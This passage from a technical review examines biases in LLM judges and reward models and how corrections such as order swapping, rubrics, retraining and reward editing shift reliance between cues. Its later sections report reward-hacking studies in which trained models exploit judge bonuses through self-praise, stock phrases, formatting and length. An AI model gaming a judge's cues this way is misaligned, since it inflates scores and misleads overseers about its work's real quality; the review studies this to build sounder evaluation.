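A longer description of the relevant type of harm did not produce this gain. With it, Hy3 reached 86.9% agreement, slightly less than with the general prompt. The specific questions seem to matter, which fits Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant's untested suggestion to ask whether a reply contains a particular kind of harm instead of which reply is safer. But Li, Huang and colleagues did not compare the same replies with and without added cues such as apologies, so the gain doesn't show how much less an apology would sway the judge.

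Instructions may also fail when they conflict with what a judge learned in training. *Safety is Contextual, LLM-Judges Are Not* (Alloula, Licini and colleagues, 2026) changed the definition of safety given to 13 judges. On prompts in four languages, the judges changed about 5% of their verdicts when they should have changed more than 15%. Under the ordinary definition, they were about as accurate whether or not the definition was in the prompt. When the researchers replaced "safe" and "unsafe" with classes 1 and 2 and removed any mention of safety, the judges adapted more than twice as well. An operator could try the same neutral labels in a rubric, although the study did not test surface cues.

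### Retraining on harmful and harmless paraphrases

In *Guarding the Meaning*, Pinneri and Louizos (2025) retrained six models that detect harm. They generated paraphrases of each reply, filtered them with a language model, and trained each detector to give every version the same safety score. The method needs no human labels, but it does need a target score for each set of paraphrases. Using the average score as the target worked badly because it pushed scores towards "safe", so the detectors became more consistent by missing more harm. Instead, they chose the target based on the shape of the score distribution, usually leaning towards the less safe scores.

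They measured the share of replies for which at least one paraphrase changed the label, averaged over replies that the detector had rated safe, unsafe or uncertain. Retraining cut this share by 45% to 81%, and accuracy on a separate set of human-labelled replies rose by 1 to 3 points for five of the six detectors. The gains carried over only partly to styles absent from training, such as legal language and pirate talk. Labels became more stable for replies that a detector had confidently rated unsafe, but three of the six detectors became less stable on replies they had confidently rated safe.

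The method assumes that paraphrases are equally harmful. One of the paper's examples pairs a formal statement that people must return to their "respective national jurisdictions" with "They should go back to their own country," a familiar expression of contempt for immigrants. Llama Guard 3 gave the formal version a safety score of 0.50 and the other 0.02 before retraining, and 0.19 and 0.06 afterwards. Retraining narrowed the gap, but part of the original gap may have been justified. The filter could not catch this problem because it was prompted to check whether two sentences had the same meaning regardless of style.

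### Which corrections are likely to transfer

Several of the other techniques have evidence only from general or factual tasks, and the reasons to expect transfer differ.

| Correction | Evidence on harm or ethics | Reason to expect transfer |
|---|---|---|
| Swapping the order | Order effects measured on harm comparisons | Strong: the cancellation doesn't depend on the subject |
| Juries | Tested; bias for apologies and order remains | Good only if members have different biases |
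| Rubrics | Higher agreement; effect of cues not measured | Fair, if the criteria cover harmful tone |
| Warnings | Tested on harm; *OMIT the Action* tests prompting on moral questions | Uncertain: results depend on the judge and the wording |
| Softened labels | Used for harm labels in *Constitutional AI*, without measurements | Good, but the judge keeps its preference |
| Retraining | Tested with paraphrases | Fair for apologies, poor where wording carries harm |
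| Reference answers | General or factual tasks only | Weak, except for factual claims within a reply |
| Self-criticism | General or factual tasks only | Uncertain: the critic may accept an apology as a safety feature |
| Neutral rewriting | General or factual tasks only | Weak, unless the record keeps contempt, praise and warnings |
| Style control and subtracting a trend | General or factual tasks only | Weak: apologies and safety go together |

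The correction in the last row can bias a fair judge's scores. In the test set where 80% of safe replies and 10% of unsafe ones contain an apology, a perfect judge would give every safe reply 1 and every unsafe reply 0. Its average score would be 0.89 for replies with an apology and 0.18 for those without. Subtracting these averages would leave a plain refusal with 0.82 and an apologetic refusal with 0.11, although the judge gave both a 1. Style control makes the same kind of error when apologies correlate with safety within each model's replies.

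Training on the four replies from the worked example would avoid this error. A developer could label each pair that differs only in the apology as a tie, and mark either refusal as better than either set of posts. The apology would then appear equally often in safe and unsafe replies, so the judge could not use it to predict the label. For pairs that differ in contempt or encouragement, the developer would mark the reply with the worse tone as the loser. People would need to decide which pairs to label this way.

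## Whether a corrected judge leans on other cues

Most corrections target one cue, and most tests of them measure only that cue. A judge that no longer favours long answers may instead pick a wrong answer because it has headers, and a test of length bias alone would not detect this. *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024), a survey of machine-learning models that rely on misleading features, warns that removing a known feature can lead a model to exploit others that nobody has identified.

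Suppose an operator corrects a judge for length, and its verdicts then follow formatting more often. There are three possible explanations:

- A shift: the correction has made the judge give formatting more weight.
- Unmasking: formatting has the same weight as before, but length used to outweigh it in some pairs and no longer does.
- An added cue: the correction itself gives the judge something new to respond to. A rubric that asks for clarity, for example, may lead it to reward headers and lists.

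The remedy depends on why the corrected judge leans on another cue. If the correction shifted the judge to that cue, a different method of correction is needed. If it unmasked a bias toward formatting, a second correction should target formatting. If the instructions added the cue, they need to change. Overcorrection after retraining is a separate problem because it reverses the judge's response to the same cue. A strict warning that leads the judge to call ties between answers that really differ is also a separate problem. Self-preference returned in Mahbub and Feng's paraphrasing test, which looks like unmasking, since the judge's own belief could decide the verdict once both answers had the same style.

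### How a shift can arise

Let $L$ and $F$ be the differences in length and formatting between two answers, each scaled to a standard deviation of 1. Suppose the preference labels depend on length by 0.4 and on formatting by 0.2, and the two cues have a correlation of 0.6:

$$y=0.4\,L+0.2\,F+\varepsilon$$

where $y$ is the margin of preference and $\varepsilon$ is everything else. A judge that is a linear regression on both cues learns the weights 0.4 and 0.2. If the developer fits it without access to length, formatting has to stand in for length. One extra unit of formatting comes with 0.6 extra units of length on average, so the weight on formatting becomes

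$$0.2+0.6\times0.4=0.44$$

If the developer instead fits the judge with both cues and then sets the length weight to zero, formatting keeps its weight of 0.2. Both judges ignore length, but one relies on formatting more than twice as much as the other.

The same model shows what other corrections would do. The rows with ties assume that each cue named has one tied pair for every ordinary pair, and that the tied pairs differ in that cue as much as the ordinary pairs do.

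| Correction | Weight on length | Weight on formatting |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.40 | 0.20 |
| Fit with both cues, then set length to zero | 0 | 0.20 |
| Fit without access to length | 0 | 0.44 |
| Add ties that differ only in length | 0.16 | 0.35 |
| Add ties for length and ties for formatting | 0.21 | 0.16 |
| Subtract the average score at each length | −0.12 | 0.20 |

Adding ties for length alone shifts some of the judge's reliance from length to formatting. The ordinary labels still reward length, but the ties discourage the judge from using it, so the regression fits part of the labels using formatting instead. Adding ties for both cues prevents this. Subtracting the length trend doesn't change the judge's reliance on formatting, but it overcorrects for length, because long answers in this example get some of their higher average score from formatting.

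This arithmetic is exact only for linear regression. In a logistic regression, leaving out a cue also shrinks the other weights slightly, so 0.44 would be about 0.43 if the cues were normally distributed. A language model is much more complicated than either, so the example shows only that a shift is possible, and that it is more likely when the cues are correlated, the labels still reward the cue that the judge can't use, and nothing stops the judge from using the substitute. LMSYS's regression on human votes met these conditions, and the coefficient for lists rose sharply when LMSYS left length out.

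Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026), in *One Bias After Another*, used a correction that resembles setting a weight to zero. They recorded a reward model's activations, the internal numbers from which it calculates its score, for wordy and concise versions of correct answers. The average difference between the two gave them a direction $\mathbf p$ that represents length. They then removed the part of each answer's activations $\mathbf h$ that lies along this direction:

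$$\mathbf h_{\text{new}}=\mathbf h-(\mathbf p^\top\mathbf h)\,\mathbf p$$

On a set of general instructions, this correction cut the average strength of the correlation between reward and length among answers to the same prompt from 0.10 to 0.04 across five reward models. Similar corrections reduced penalties for hedged answers and, in some models, the effect of order. But Fein and colleagues could not reduce agreement with users' wrong suggestions without harming other behaviour, such as agreement with correct ones. To explain the failures, they suggest that cues are so closely tied to quality and to each other that removing one direction may "redirect rather than remove the bias", but they did not measure this.

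Removing a direction could instead reduce the judge's reliance on a related cue. Suppose the final score is a weighted sum of the activations, and the directions for length and formatting overlap by 0.6. With the weights from the example, removing the length direction would change formatting's effect from 0.2 to $0.2-0.6\times0.4=-0.04$, so the judge would lose its preference for formatting as well as for length. Only a test of formatting bias before and after the correction could show which effect occurs.

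### Cues that another cue was hiding

*Peel, Don't Whack* (Alavi, 2026) analyses unmasking in image classifiers. In its model, each cue adds a fixed amount to the score or subtracts one from it, and the cues are related to each other only through the right answer. Removing one cue therefore leaves the weights of the others in the same proportions, though accuracy can still fall on some examples.

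Suppose a judge compares two answers. The better one leads by 0.5 on content and gains 0.8 for its length, while the worse one gains 1.0 for its formatting. The better answer wins by $0.5+0.8-1.0=0.3$. After a correction removes the length bonus, it loses by 0.5. The judge gives formatting the same weight as before, but the length bonus no longer offsets it.

Alavi proves that in this model the correction never makes the worst case worse. If the worse answer is both longer and better formatted, it leads by 1.3 before the correction and by 0.5 afterwards. The judge doesn't need a correction for every cue, because it gets a pair right whenever the better answer's lead on content exceeds the sum of the remaining cues.

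He tested the prediction on photographs of land birds and water birds. The background matched the type of bird in 95% of the training images, and a watermark matched it in 90%. Randomising one cue during training made the classifier less accurate on images where only the other cue was misleading.

| Cue randomised in training | Accuracy when only the background misleads | Accuracy when only the watermark misleads | Accuracy on the worst combination |
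|---|---|---|---|
| None | 91.9% | 97.3% | 66.5% |
| Background | – | 93.5% | 93.4% |
| Watermark | 86.2% | – | 85.8% |
| Both | – | – | 98.2% |

A shift would also lower accuracy on these images, so the table alone doesn't prove unmasking. Alavi found better evidence in an experiment with four artificial cues, which measured how much a cue contributed to each image's score. Subtracting that contribution predicted the size of later accuracy changes well, with a correlation of 0.85. But these are image classifiers trained on planted cues, and nobody has shown that language-model judges combine cues so simply.

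A test that counts changed verdicts can miss a hidden cue. When Alavi planted eight cues, changing any one of them rarely altered the classifier's decision, because the other seven outweighed it. In three of five runs, such a test found no cues. A test that measured changes in the score found all eight.

Cue-perturbed pairs don't fully solve this problem for judges, because the answers in a pair always have an order. Suppose a judge adds 3 to the log-odds of the first answer and 0.5 to the log-odds of the formatted answer. It picks the formatted answer 97% of the time when that answer comes first and 8% when it comes second, which gives a bias score of 0.05. If the operator averages the log-odds over both orders, the formatted answer wins 62% of the time and the bias score is 0.24. Formatting adds 0.5 in both cases, but the correction for order appears to have made the formatting bias five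 times worse. Comparing log-odds before and after a correction avoids this mistake.

### One set of judges, several corrections

Soumik compared the side effects of several corrections on the same judges. He wrote a baseline prompt and eight corrections, and gives his main results for four: swapping the order of the answers, a rubric, step-by-step reasoning, and a combination of all three. His controlled pairs come from 50 questions on mathematics, coding, facts, creative writing and following instructions. Besides the padded, formatted and identical answers, he included 25 pairs that matched a full answer with a copy cut to about 40% of its length. A good judge should prefer the full version, so these pairs test whether a correction has made the judge ignore length even when the longer answer is more complete.

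Step-by-step reasoning reduced the bias towards markdown the most, lowering the bias score from 0.76 to 0.60 for Gemini 2.5 Pro and from 0.68 to 0.49 for Claude Sonnet 4. If an ideal judge would score 0, this removed 21% and 28% of the bias. Swapping the order of the answers changed formatting bias by at most 0.06, as expected, since it cancels only the effect of position.

The table shows what happened to length bias under step-by-step reasoning, and how often the judges were right on LLMBar's pairs with an attractive wrong answer.

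| Judge | Length bias, baseline → step by step | LLMBar, baseline | Order swap | Rubric | Step by step |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.40 → 0.40 | 83.5% | 76.0% | 84.0% | 83.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | −0.12 → 0.06 | 74.0% | 70.0% | 74.0% | 87.0% |
| GPT-4o | −0.04 → 0.26 | 73.4% | 62.3% | 71.9% | 76.4% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.44 → 0.46 | 66.5% | 60.0% | 58.5% | 70.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.24 → 0.32 | 80.0% | 78.5% | 82.0% | 83.0% |

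With step-by-step reasoning, four of the five judges chose the longer answer more often. Llama's change was a single verdict, and Claude ended up with a weaker length preference than before. GPT-4o's change is harder to dismiss, since at least 8 of its 50 verdicts must have changed. All five judges still preferred the full answer to the shortened copy at least 92% of the time.

An added cue seems to explain these figures better than unmasking or a shift from formatting to length. Soumik suggests that the more elaborate prompts may lead a judge to see the longer answer as more thorough. If judges had shifted weight from formatting to length, those whose formatting bias fell most should have gained the most length bias. But Gemini 2.5 Pro's formatting bias fell by 0.16 and its length bias did not change, while GPT-4o gained the most length bias despite having hardly any formatting bias to lose.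 Unmasking is also unlikely, because the padded pairs were meant to differ only in length and order had little effect on these judges.

The combined prompt may also have added a cue. Claude's formatting bias fell to 0.49 with step-by-step reasoning alone, but was 0.73 with the rubric and order swap added. For Gemini 2.5 Pro, the figures were 0.60 and 0.74. Swapping barely affects formatting bias, so the rubric probably cancelled most of the improvement. Its criteria were accuracy, relevance, completeness, clarity and depth of reasoning. Markdown can make an answer look clearer, and padding can make it look more complete and deeper. With only 50 questions, this explanation is plausible but not established.

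The order swap lowered accuracy on LLMBar for all five judges, by up to 11 points (the paper's text gives a maximum of 13, but its results table doesn't support that). The loss comes from the tie rule, so it doesn't mean the judges relied more on superficial features.

The study has other limits. In the rubric condition, the judge wrote its verdict in a separate field, and the verdict didn't have to match its scores, so the results don't show what happens when the operator calculates the verdict from the criteria. The paper reports in one place that three gains in agreement with people survive a correction for multiple comparisons, and in another that two do. Judging by the p-values in its tables, three survive in the regression and two in a simpler paired test. An earlier version of the analysis found larger side effects between biases, but only because it scored the padded pairs by position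 instead of actual length. None of the five judges is a current model, so newer ones may respond differently.

### When judges debate

Some developers try to make verdicts more reliable by having several models discuss them. Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Judging with Many Minds*, tested whether this reduces bias. A judge scored two answers and explained its scores. A second model, the critic, commented on this judgment and gave its own. The judge then revised or kept its verdict. This continued for three rounds. The prompt encouraged the critic to disagree with the judge.

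The team ran each debate with the original prompt and with a changed one, and measured how often the final verdict stayed the same. It tested four changes on 480 pairs from MT-Bench and 439 from a second collection. The table shows the results on MT-Bench when DeepSeek-V3 played both roles.

| Change to the prompt | Same verdict, no debate | After one round | After three rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
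| Answers in the other order | 82.1% | 71.5% | 71.7% |
| One answer lengthened | 74.6% | 68.7% | 70.4% |
| Claim that most people prefer one answer | 74.8% | 72.1% | 71.9% |
| Judge reasons through the task first | 88.3% | 75.8% | 71.7% |

Consistency fell after the first round for all nine pairings of judge and critic, on all four tests and both collections. Further rounds did not restore it. Ma and colleagues conclude that debate amplifies bias.

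The data support the weaker claim that debate makes verdicts less stable. If a debate reversed a random tenth of a judge's verdicts, two debates about the same unchanged prompt would agree only $0.9^2+0.1^2$, or 82%, of the time, even if no cue had any influence. Measuring bias would require subtracting this random variation, or counting how often the verdict moved towards the longer answer rather than away from it. The last row of the table gives another reason to doubt that the falls measure bias, because it shows the largest fall even though reasoning through the task first isn't a surface cue.

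Either way, the results don't support a shift, in which one cue loses influence as another gains it, because the judge became less consistent on every test. If bias did increase, the most likely source is something the debate adds, such as pressure from a critic whose instructions encourage disagreement.

The choice of critic made a large difference. One critic Ma and colleagues used was a version of Qwen1.5 32B modified so that the order of the answers can't affect it. When the two answers in each MT-Bench pair were swapped, GPT-4o mini kept its verdict on 79.3% of pairs when judging alone, 64.8% after three rounds with itself as critic, and 83.1% after three rounds with the modified critic. A critic that makes the same comments in either order pulls the judge towards the same verdict. This test covered only order, so the judge may also have adopted the critic's other preferences, such as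 one for longer answers, and the figures wouldn't show it.

In an alternative design, several judges give separate verdicts without debating, and a final judge reads them and either selects one or reaches its own. Average consistency stayed within about two points of a single judge's. With GPT-4o mini as the final judge and a pool of four models, consistency under swapping rose from 79.3% to 85.4% on the second collection, while consistency under lengthening fell from 78.9% to 76.8%. The same arrangement improved both on MT-Bench, so a gain under swapping did not always come with a loss under lengthening.

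### Biases outside the usual lists

All of these tests use cues that researchers chose in advance. Lai, Ou and colleagues (2026), in *BiasScope*, automated the search for others. The method works as follows:

1. A large model, the teacher, rewrites the worse answer in each pair to add one of seven known biases.
2. The judge under study compares the answers and explains its verdicts. The method keeps the wrong verdicts and asks the judge to explain them further.
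3. The teacher reads these explanations, names the biases that they suggest and merges duplicates.
4. To check each new bias, the teacher adds it to the wrong answers in JudgeBench. If the judge makes more errors than before, the bias joins the list, and the search starts again.

The search ran for up to four rounds on seven small open models and found between 14 and 48 additional biases per judge. Examples include preferences for novel information and for answers that match the wording of a source exactly. On average, these biases raised the judges' error rates by 6.9 points.

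The number of biases is probably too high. A bias passes the check if errors increase at all, so a rewrite with no real effect could pass by chance almost half the time. The judge with 48 biases, Qwen2.5 1.5B, was already wrong on 48.6% of the original pairs, which is close to guessing. A rewrite by a much larger model may also make a wrong answer more convincing in ways unrelated to the named bias.

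Length may also explain part of the effect. In a check on RewardBench, rewriting the answers raised Llama 3.1 8B's error rate from 24.9% to 46.4%, but also made them about 30% longer. When Lai and colleagues cut the rewritten answers to roughly their original length, the error rate fell to 27.9%. The corresponding rates for Mistral 7B were 34.7%, 54.7% and 36.1%. Lai and colleagues stress that errors remained above the original level, but shortening the answers removed about nine tenths of the increase. It also removed much of the text that carried the new bias, so the check can't show whether length or content misled the judges.

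The stronger evidence is that the biases also affect other models. Lai and colleagues took ten biases found in the smallest judge, used them to rewrite JudgeBench, and kept 1,178 pairs that had misled another model, Qwen3 32B, in both answer orders. GPT-4o was wrong on 74.7% of these pairs, and four of the five large models tested scored at or below chance. The pairs are harder than ordinary material because they had already misled one model, but GPT-4o played no part in selecting them. The fifth model, Doubao-Seed-1.6, was wrong on only 20.4%, so the weaknesses are common but not universal.

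None of the judges in this search had been corrected for bias, so the results don't show a shift. They do make unmasking more plausible, because judges evidently have many preferences that the usual tests don't detect. An operator who looked for these preferences only after a correction might blame the correction for biases the judge already had.

Lai and colleagues also retrained two judges on preference pairs in which the losing answers displayed the biases they had found. Error rates on RewardBench fell from 14.3% to 13.3% for Mistral 7B and from 21.5% to 20.3% for Llama 3.1 8B. Training on the original pairs instead raised them to 20.6% and 23.2%. However, RewardBench was also where they had searched for biases, and an overall error rate doesn't measure whether the retrained judges came to rely on other cues.

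An operator could test for a shift directly by running the same search on a judge before and after a correction, then measuring every bias found in either run on both versions. A bias whose effect on the log-odds grew would be evidence of a shift or an added cue, while a constant effect would be evidence of unmasking. The test would still miss some biases. In one round of searching on another benchmark, Lai and colleagues found 12 biases in Mistral 7B with a quarter of the data and 27 with all of it.

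## What corrected feedback does to the model trained on it

A small bias in the judge does limited damage to a ranking because the answers are already written. If the judge adds half a point for a cue, a model that always uses the cue gains only half a point over one that never does. In training, the model keeps writing new answers and learns from those that score highest, so whatever the judge still rewards after a correction tends to become more common. The judge's residual bias alone is therefore not enough to predict how strongly the trained model will use the cue.

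### Choosing the best of n answers

The simplest way to optimise against a judge is best-of-n sampling, in which a model writes $n$ answers to a prompt and the operator keeps the one with the highest score. Suppose the score is

$$S=Q+bC$$

where $Q$ is quality, normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1, $C$ is 1 if the answer has the cue and 0 if not, and $b$ is the bonus. One answer in five has the cue, which is unrelated to quality. The table shows how often the winning answer has it.

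| Answers to choose from | Bonus of 0.5 | Bonus of 0.25 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 20% |
| 4 | 29% | 24% |
| 16 | 37% | 28% |
| 64 | 44% | 31% |
| 256 | 50% | 33% |

The share of winning answers that have the cue grows because a larger $n$ raises the score needed to win. With a bonus of 0.5, an answer with the cue is about 3 times as likely as one without it to score above 2, and 4.6 times as likely to score above 3. If outstanding answers are more common than a normal distribution predicts, the share can level off.

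Reinforcement learning can go much further. Developers usually maximise the average reward minus a penalty, weighted by $\beta$, for moving away from the starting model. The best solution multiplies the probability of each answer by $e^{r/\beta}$, where $r$ is its reward, and then rescales. If the cue is unrelated to quality, its odds change by a fixed factor:

$$\text{odds after}=\text{odds before}\times e^{b/\beta}$$

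The judge from the earlier examples gives long answers a bonus of 0.41. With $\beta=0.1$, training on its feedback would raise a model's share of long answers from 20% to 94%. Halving the bonus would lower the final share only to 66%, and removing nine tenths of the bonus would lower it to 27%. Real training usually stops before the model reaches these levels, but the calculation shows why removing half of a judge's bias may not remove half of the bias's effect on the trained model.

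### A few hundred biased pairs

Zhang, Xiong and colleagues (2024), in *From Lists to Emojis*, measured how little biased data it takes to change a model's formatting. They removed every example with bold text or lists from a set of preference pairs, then added a few pairs in which an answer with formatting beat the same answer without it. Without the added pairs, the reward model chose the version with a list 51% of the time. This rose to 71.5% when the added pairs made up 0.14% of the data, and to 77.5% when they made up 0.7%. For bold text, 0.7% raised the rate from 57.5% to 88%.

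They then trained a language model against a reward model with both biases and counted how often its answers used each format.

| Training | Answers with bold text | Answers with lists |
|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 0.4% | 27.0% |
| DPO, one round | 4.2% | 44.8% |
| DPO, three rounds | 26.9% | 55.6% |
| PPO (reinforcement learning) | 22.7% | 46.9% |

The three-round version used no more prompts than the one-round version, but the reward model graded new answers in each round. As formatted answers became more common, the reward model had more of them to reward.

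The added pairs don't explain the whole increase. An existing model, trained from the same starting point with three rounds of DPO and an ordinary reward model, used bold text in 41.5% of its answers. In best-of-n sampling, formatting also became more common as $n$ grew for every reward model tested, including the one without added pairs. With both biases added, the share of answers with bold text rose from 42.8% to 51.9%.

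### When a model finds the bonus

A model can't learn to use a cue that never appears in its answers. Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026) studied this in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* by training Qwen3 4B on rubric scores with a known bonus. One judge scored each answer normally, and a second added 0.5 if it found a chosen cue, such as particular words, a set format, a blessing or praise of the answer itself. The bonus was large, since a normal score above 0.5 counted as success.

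The model exploited the bonus in six of eight runs, starting after 68 to 478 training steps. It exploited a cue sooner if successful early answers tended to contain it. In the other two runs, the cue was probably too rare for the model to discover.

The table shows the effect on tests of the skill the model was training for.

| Reward | Instruction following (IFBench) | Health questions (HealthBench) |
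|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 31.7 | 42.8 |
| No bonus | 33.3 | 47.4 |
| Bonus for particular words | 27.3 | 44.4 |
| Bonus for self-praise | 23.7 | 36.1 |
| Bonus for a set format | 27.3 | – |
| Bonus for blessings | – | 43.2 |

All three bonuses left the model worse at following instructions than before training, but an AI judge's scores might not show this decline. On Arena-Hard, where a judge compares answers, the self-praising model trained on instructions scored 10.5, compared with 8.5 for the model trained without a bonus.

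Wang, Hao and colleagues also varied the bonus from 0.3 to 1.0. A larger bonus made exploitation start earlier but had almost no effect on how fast it spread. At every bonus size, the set format's share of high-scoring answers took about 140 steps to rise from 20% to 30%. A correction that only shrinks a judge's bias may therefore delay exploitation rather than prevent it, although the experiments tested added bonuses, not corrections.

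### Learning length separately

RRM and Crome change the training pairs to make a reward model less biased. *ODIN* (2024) changes the training objective instead. The reward model produces two numbers for each answer, $r_Q$ for quality and $r_L$ for length, and their sum has to explain the human preferences. With $+$ marking the preferred answer and $-$ the rejected one, the ranking loss is

$$\mathcal L_{\text{rank}}=-\log\sigma\big(r_Q^{+}+r_L^{+}-r_Q^{-}-r_L^{-}\big)$$

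A second loss pushes the correlation $\rho$ between quality and length towards zero and the correlation between the length output and actual length towards one:

$$\mathcal L_{\text{len}}=\big|\rho(r_Q,\text{length})\big|-\rho(r_L,\text{length})$$

The full objective applies this loss to the preferred and the rejected answers separately. It also adds a term that keeps the weights of the two outputs, $W_Q$ and $W_L$, at right angles:

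$$\mathcal L=\mathcal L_{\text{rank}}+\lambda_L\big(\mathcal L_{\text{len}}^{+}+\mathcal L_{\text{len}}^{-}\big)+\lambda_O\big|W_QW_L^{\top}\big|$$

The developer then discards the length output $r_L$ and trains the language model on the quality output $r_Q$ alone. Because $r_L$ accounts for the preference for long answers in the labels, $r_Q$ is less likely to reward formatting as a substitute for length. In the earlier linear example, this objective would leave the weight on formatting at 0.20.

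The rank correlation between reward and length fell from 0.42 to 0.01, while accuracy fell only from 70.1% to 69.2%. But the corrected reward model still favored the longer answer within pairs. It agreed with people 82.4% of the time when they had preferred the longer answer, but only 45.4% of the time when they had preferred the shorter one. Since people chose the longer answer in 66% of the test pairs, these figures imply that the corrected reward model chose it in about 73%, compared with 78% for the ordinary one. A likely reason is that the length loss mostly compares answers to different prompts. It can remove the overall correlation but leave a preference for the longer of two answers to the same prompt, which is what the language model can exploit.

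Training with ODIN's corrected reward produced better models. The researchers trained Vicuna 7B with two reinforcement-learning algorithms and many settings, then had GPT-4 compare the results with the starting model. At any average length of 210 tokens or more, the best models trained with ODIN outscored the best ones trained with an ordinary reward model, even when a length penalty was added to the ordinary reward. Eight students also preferred ODIN's answers at each of three lengths, with 60 prompts per length. These comparisons match models by length, so they don't measure how much extra length the correction prevented.

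Zhang and colleagues adapted the method to bold text and lists. The reward model's preference for bold fell from 89% to 50.5% and for lists from 92.5% to 53%, with little change in accuracy. Many training batches had no bold text, which made the correlation unstable, so they skipped the loss for those batches. They used the corrected reward model to rank existing models but did not train a model with it.

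### Penalising dependence on a cue

Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Reward Hacking*, describe a causal reward model that works for any cue the developer can measure. It sorts answers into $M$ bins by the cue, such as ranges of length, and penalises differences between the bins' rewards:

$$-\mathbb E\big[\log\sigma(r^{+}-r^{-})\big]+\lambda\sum_{m,m'}\text{MMD}\big(P_m(r),P_{m'}(r)\big)$$

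$P_m(r)$ is the distribution of rewards in bin $m$, and MMD (maximum mean discrepancy) measures how far apart two distributions are. The unconditional version compares all answers, while the conditional version compares preferred answers only with preferred answers and rejected answers only with rejected answers.

The difference matters when the cue is correlated with quality. In the earlier example, where safe replies often contain apologies, the unconditional penalty would push a perfect judge away from its correct scores. The conditional penalty wouldn't, because that judge gives all safe replies the same score with or without an apology.

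To test the method on sycophancy, the team added "Yes, you are right." to the preferred answer in 80% of training pairs and to the rejected answer in the rest. They trained a language model on the resulting rewards and sampled 50 answers per test prompt. With an ordinary reward model, all 50 answers contained the phrase for 92.7% of prompts. The unconditional correction lowered this to 62.6% and the conditional one to 19.8%.

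This measure may greatly overstate the improvement. If every answer had an independent 97% chance of containing the phrase, all 50 would contain it on only 22% of prompts. The lowest figure could therefore come from a model that still uses the phrase almost every time. The user's suggested answer was correct in these prompts, so the test measures use of a stock phrase, not agreement with false claims.

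In a test on length, models trained with either version beat their starting model more often than models trained with an ordinary reward and a length penalty did, but the results appear only in charts.

A third test used reviews in which a topic, such as food or price, was linked to positive ratings. On restaurant reviews, the conditional version cut the bias score for price from 18.9 to 0.5 and raised accuracy. On film reviews, it also reduced bias but lowered accuracy on reviews that mentioned the topic from about 74% to 58%. The unconditional version reduced bias less and raised accuracy to 88%.

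### Training against an edited reward

More recent work corrects a finished reward model and then measures several features of the language model trained on it. Liu, Miao and colleagues (2026), in *BiasReducer*, edit only the final weights $w$ that turn a reward model's activations into a score. For each of seven attributes, including length, formatting, confidence and sycophancy, they estimate a direction $C$ in which the activations vary with that attribute, and reduce the weights along it:

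$$w'=w-\lambda\,\frac{w^{\top}C}{C^{\top}C}\,C$$

With $\lambda=1$, the score no longer varies linearly with the attribute on the data used to estimate $C$, and larger values of $\lambda$ reverse the relationship. The method picks the $\lambda$ that changes scores most while lowering accuracy by at most 2 points. This rule doesn't measure how much bias is left, so it could overcorrect. For a new dataset, the method combines edits for up to four attributes that strongly affect the scores, without needing preference labels.

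The team trained two small language models on the original and the edited reward. Claude Sonnet 5 rated the answers.

| Model | Reward | Quality (1–10) | Verbosity | Sycophancy | Words |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 4B | None (starting model) | 4.24 | 0.53 | 0.06 | 274 |
| | Original | 4.29 | 0.74 | 0.08 | 331 |
| | Edited | 4.53 | 0.58 | 0.04 | 285 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | None (starting model) | 3.85 | 0.66 | 0.06 | 301 |
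| | Original | 4.02 | 0.70 | 0.11 | 318 |
| | Edited | 4.01 | 0.55 | 0.03 | 291 |

Training on the original reward added 57 words to Qwen's answers, and the edit prevented 46 of them. With the edit, Llama's answers became shorter than before training. Sycophancy fell below its starting level in both models, but the sycophancy scores were low throughout, and no people rated the answers.

Too strong a correction can reverse what the model learns. *Unlocking the Critic* (2026) used a score that favoured short answers as a reward and subtracted varying amounts of its length trend. With no correction, training shortened answers by 35%. Two intermediate strengths changed length by −4% and +13%, and the full correction increased it by 34%. The paper treats both extremes as exploitation of the reward, since length alone doesn't make an answer more correct. A full correction estimated on a fixed set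 of answers can evidently leave a new incentive once the model starts to change.

For rubric rewards, *Rubric Dropout* (2026) proposes removing a random 30% to 50% of the criteria at each training step, so that the model can't rely on the same ones. On questions outside the training data, this raised a stronger judge's scores by up to 3% for medical questions and up to 7% for research questions. It also narrowed the gap between that judge's scores and those of the judge used in training. The gap is a general sign that the model is exploiting the training judge, but it doesn't show which cues the model exploits. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) cites earlier work in which models wrote long evaluations of their own answers to win credit from the judge.

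### Cues that the corrections did not target

There is little evidence on whether correcting one cue makes a trained model use another more. *Eliminating Inductive Bias in Reward Models with Information-Theoretic Guidance* (2025) notes that several existing corrections were designed mainly for length. ODIN's tests of trained models covered length and general performance, but not formatting or sycophancy. Liu, Miao and colleagues measured length, verbosity and sycophancy together, but their main training results omit formatting, confidence, hedging and emoji, all of which their method can edit.

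Wang, Zhao and colleagues used the causal reward model to correct for many demographic attributes at once, then measured how much gender, race and age affected the trained model's decisions. On questions that only implied these attributes, the conditional version lowered the effect of age from 0.261 to 0.060 and of race from 0.230 to 0.181, but raised the effect of gender from 0.181 to 0.264. The unconditional version lowered all three. Without margins of error, it is unclear whether the rise for gender is more than chance.

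Evidence of a side effect is stronger for a reward model. Park and colleagues retrained one on OffsetBias, and Zhang and colleagues compared it with the original. The retrained model's preference for bold text was 77.5%, down from 95.5%, but its preference for lists was 84%, up from 68.5%. With 200 pairs per cue, the rise is too large to be chance. A language model trained on the retrained model's rewards would be rewarded more often for writing lists, but the comparison did not include training one.

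The usual counts of words, lists and flattering phrases also miss some cues. Fein and colleagues warn that a reward model may favour the style of the model family it was built from, which would inflate the rewards of a language model from the same family whatever the quality of its answers. Human comparisons could reveal this problem, but of the three corrections tested most fully in training (ODIN, the causal reward model and BiasReducer), only ODIN's main results include them.
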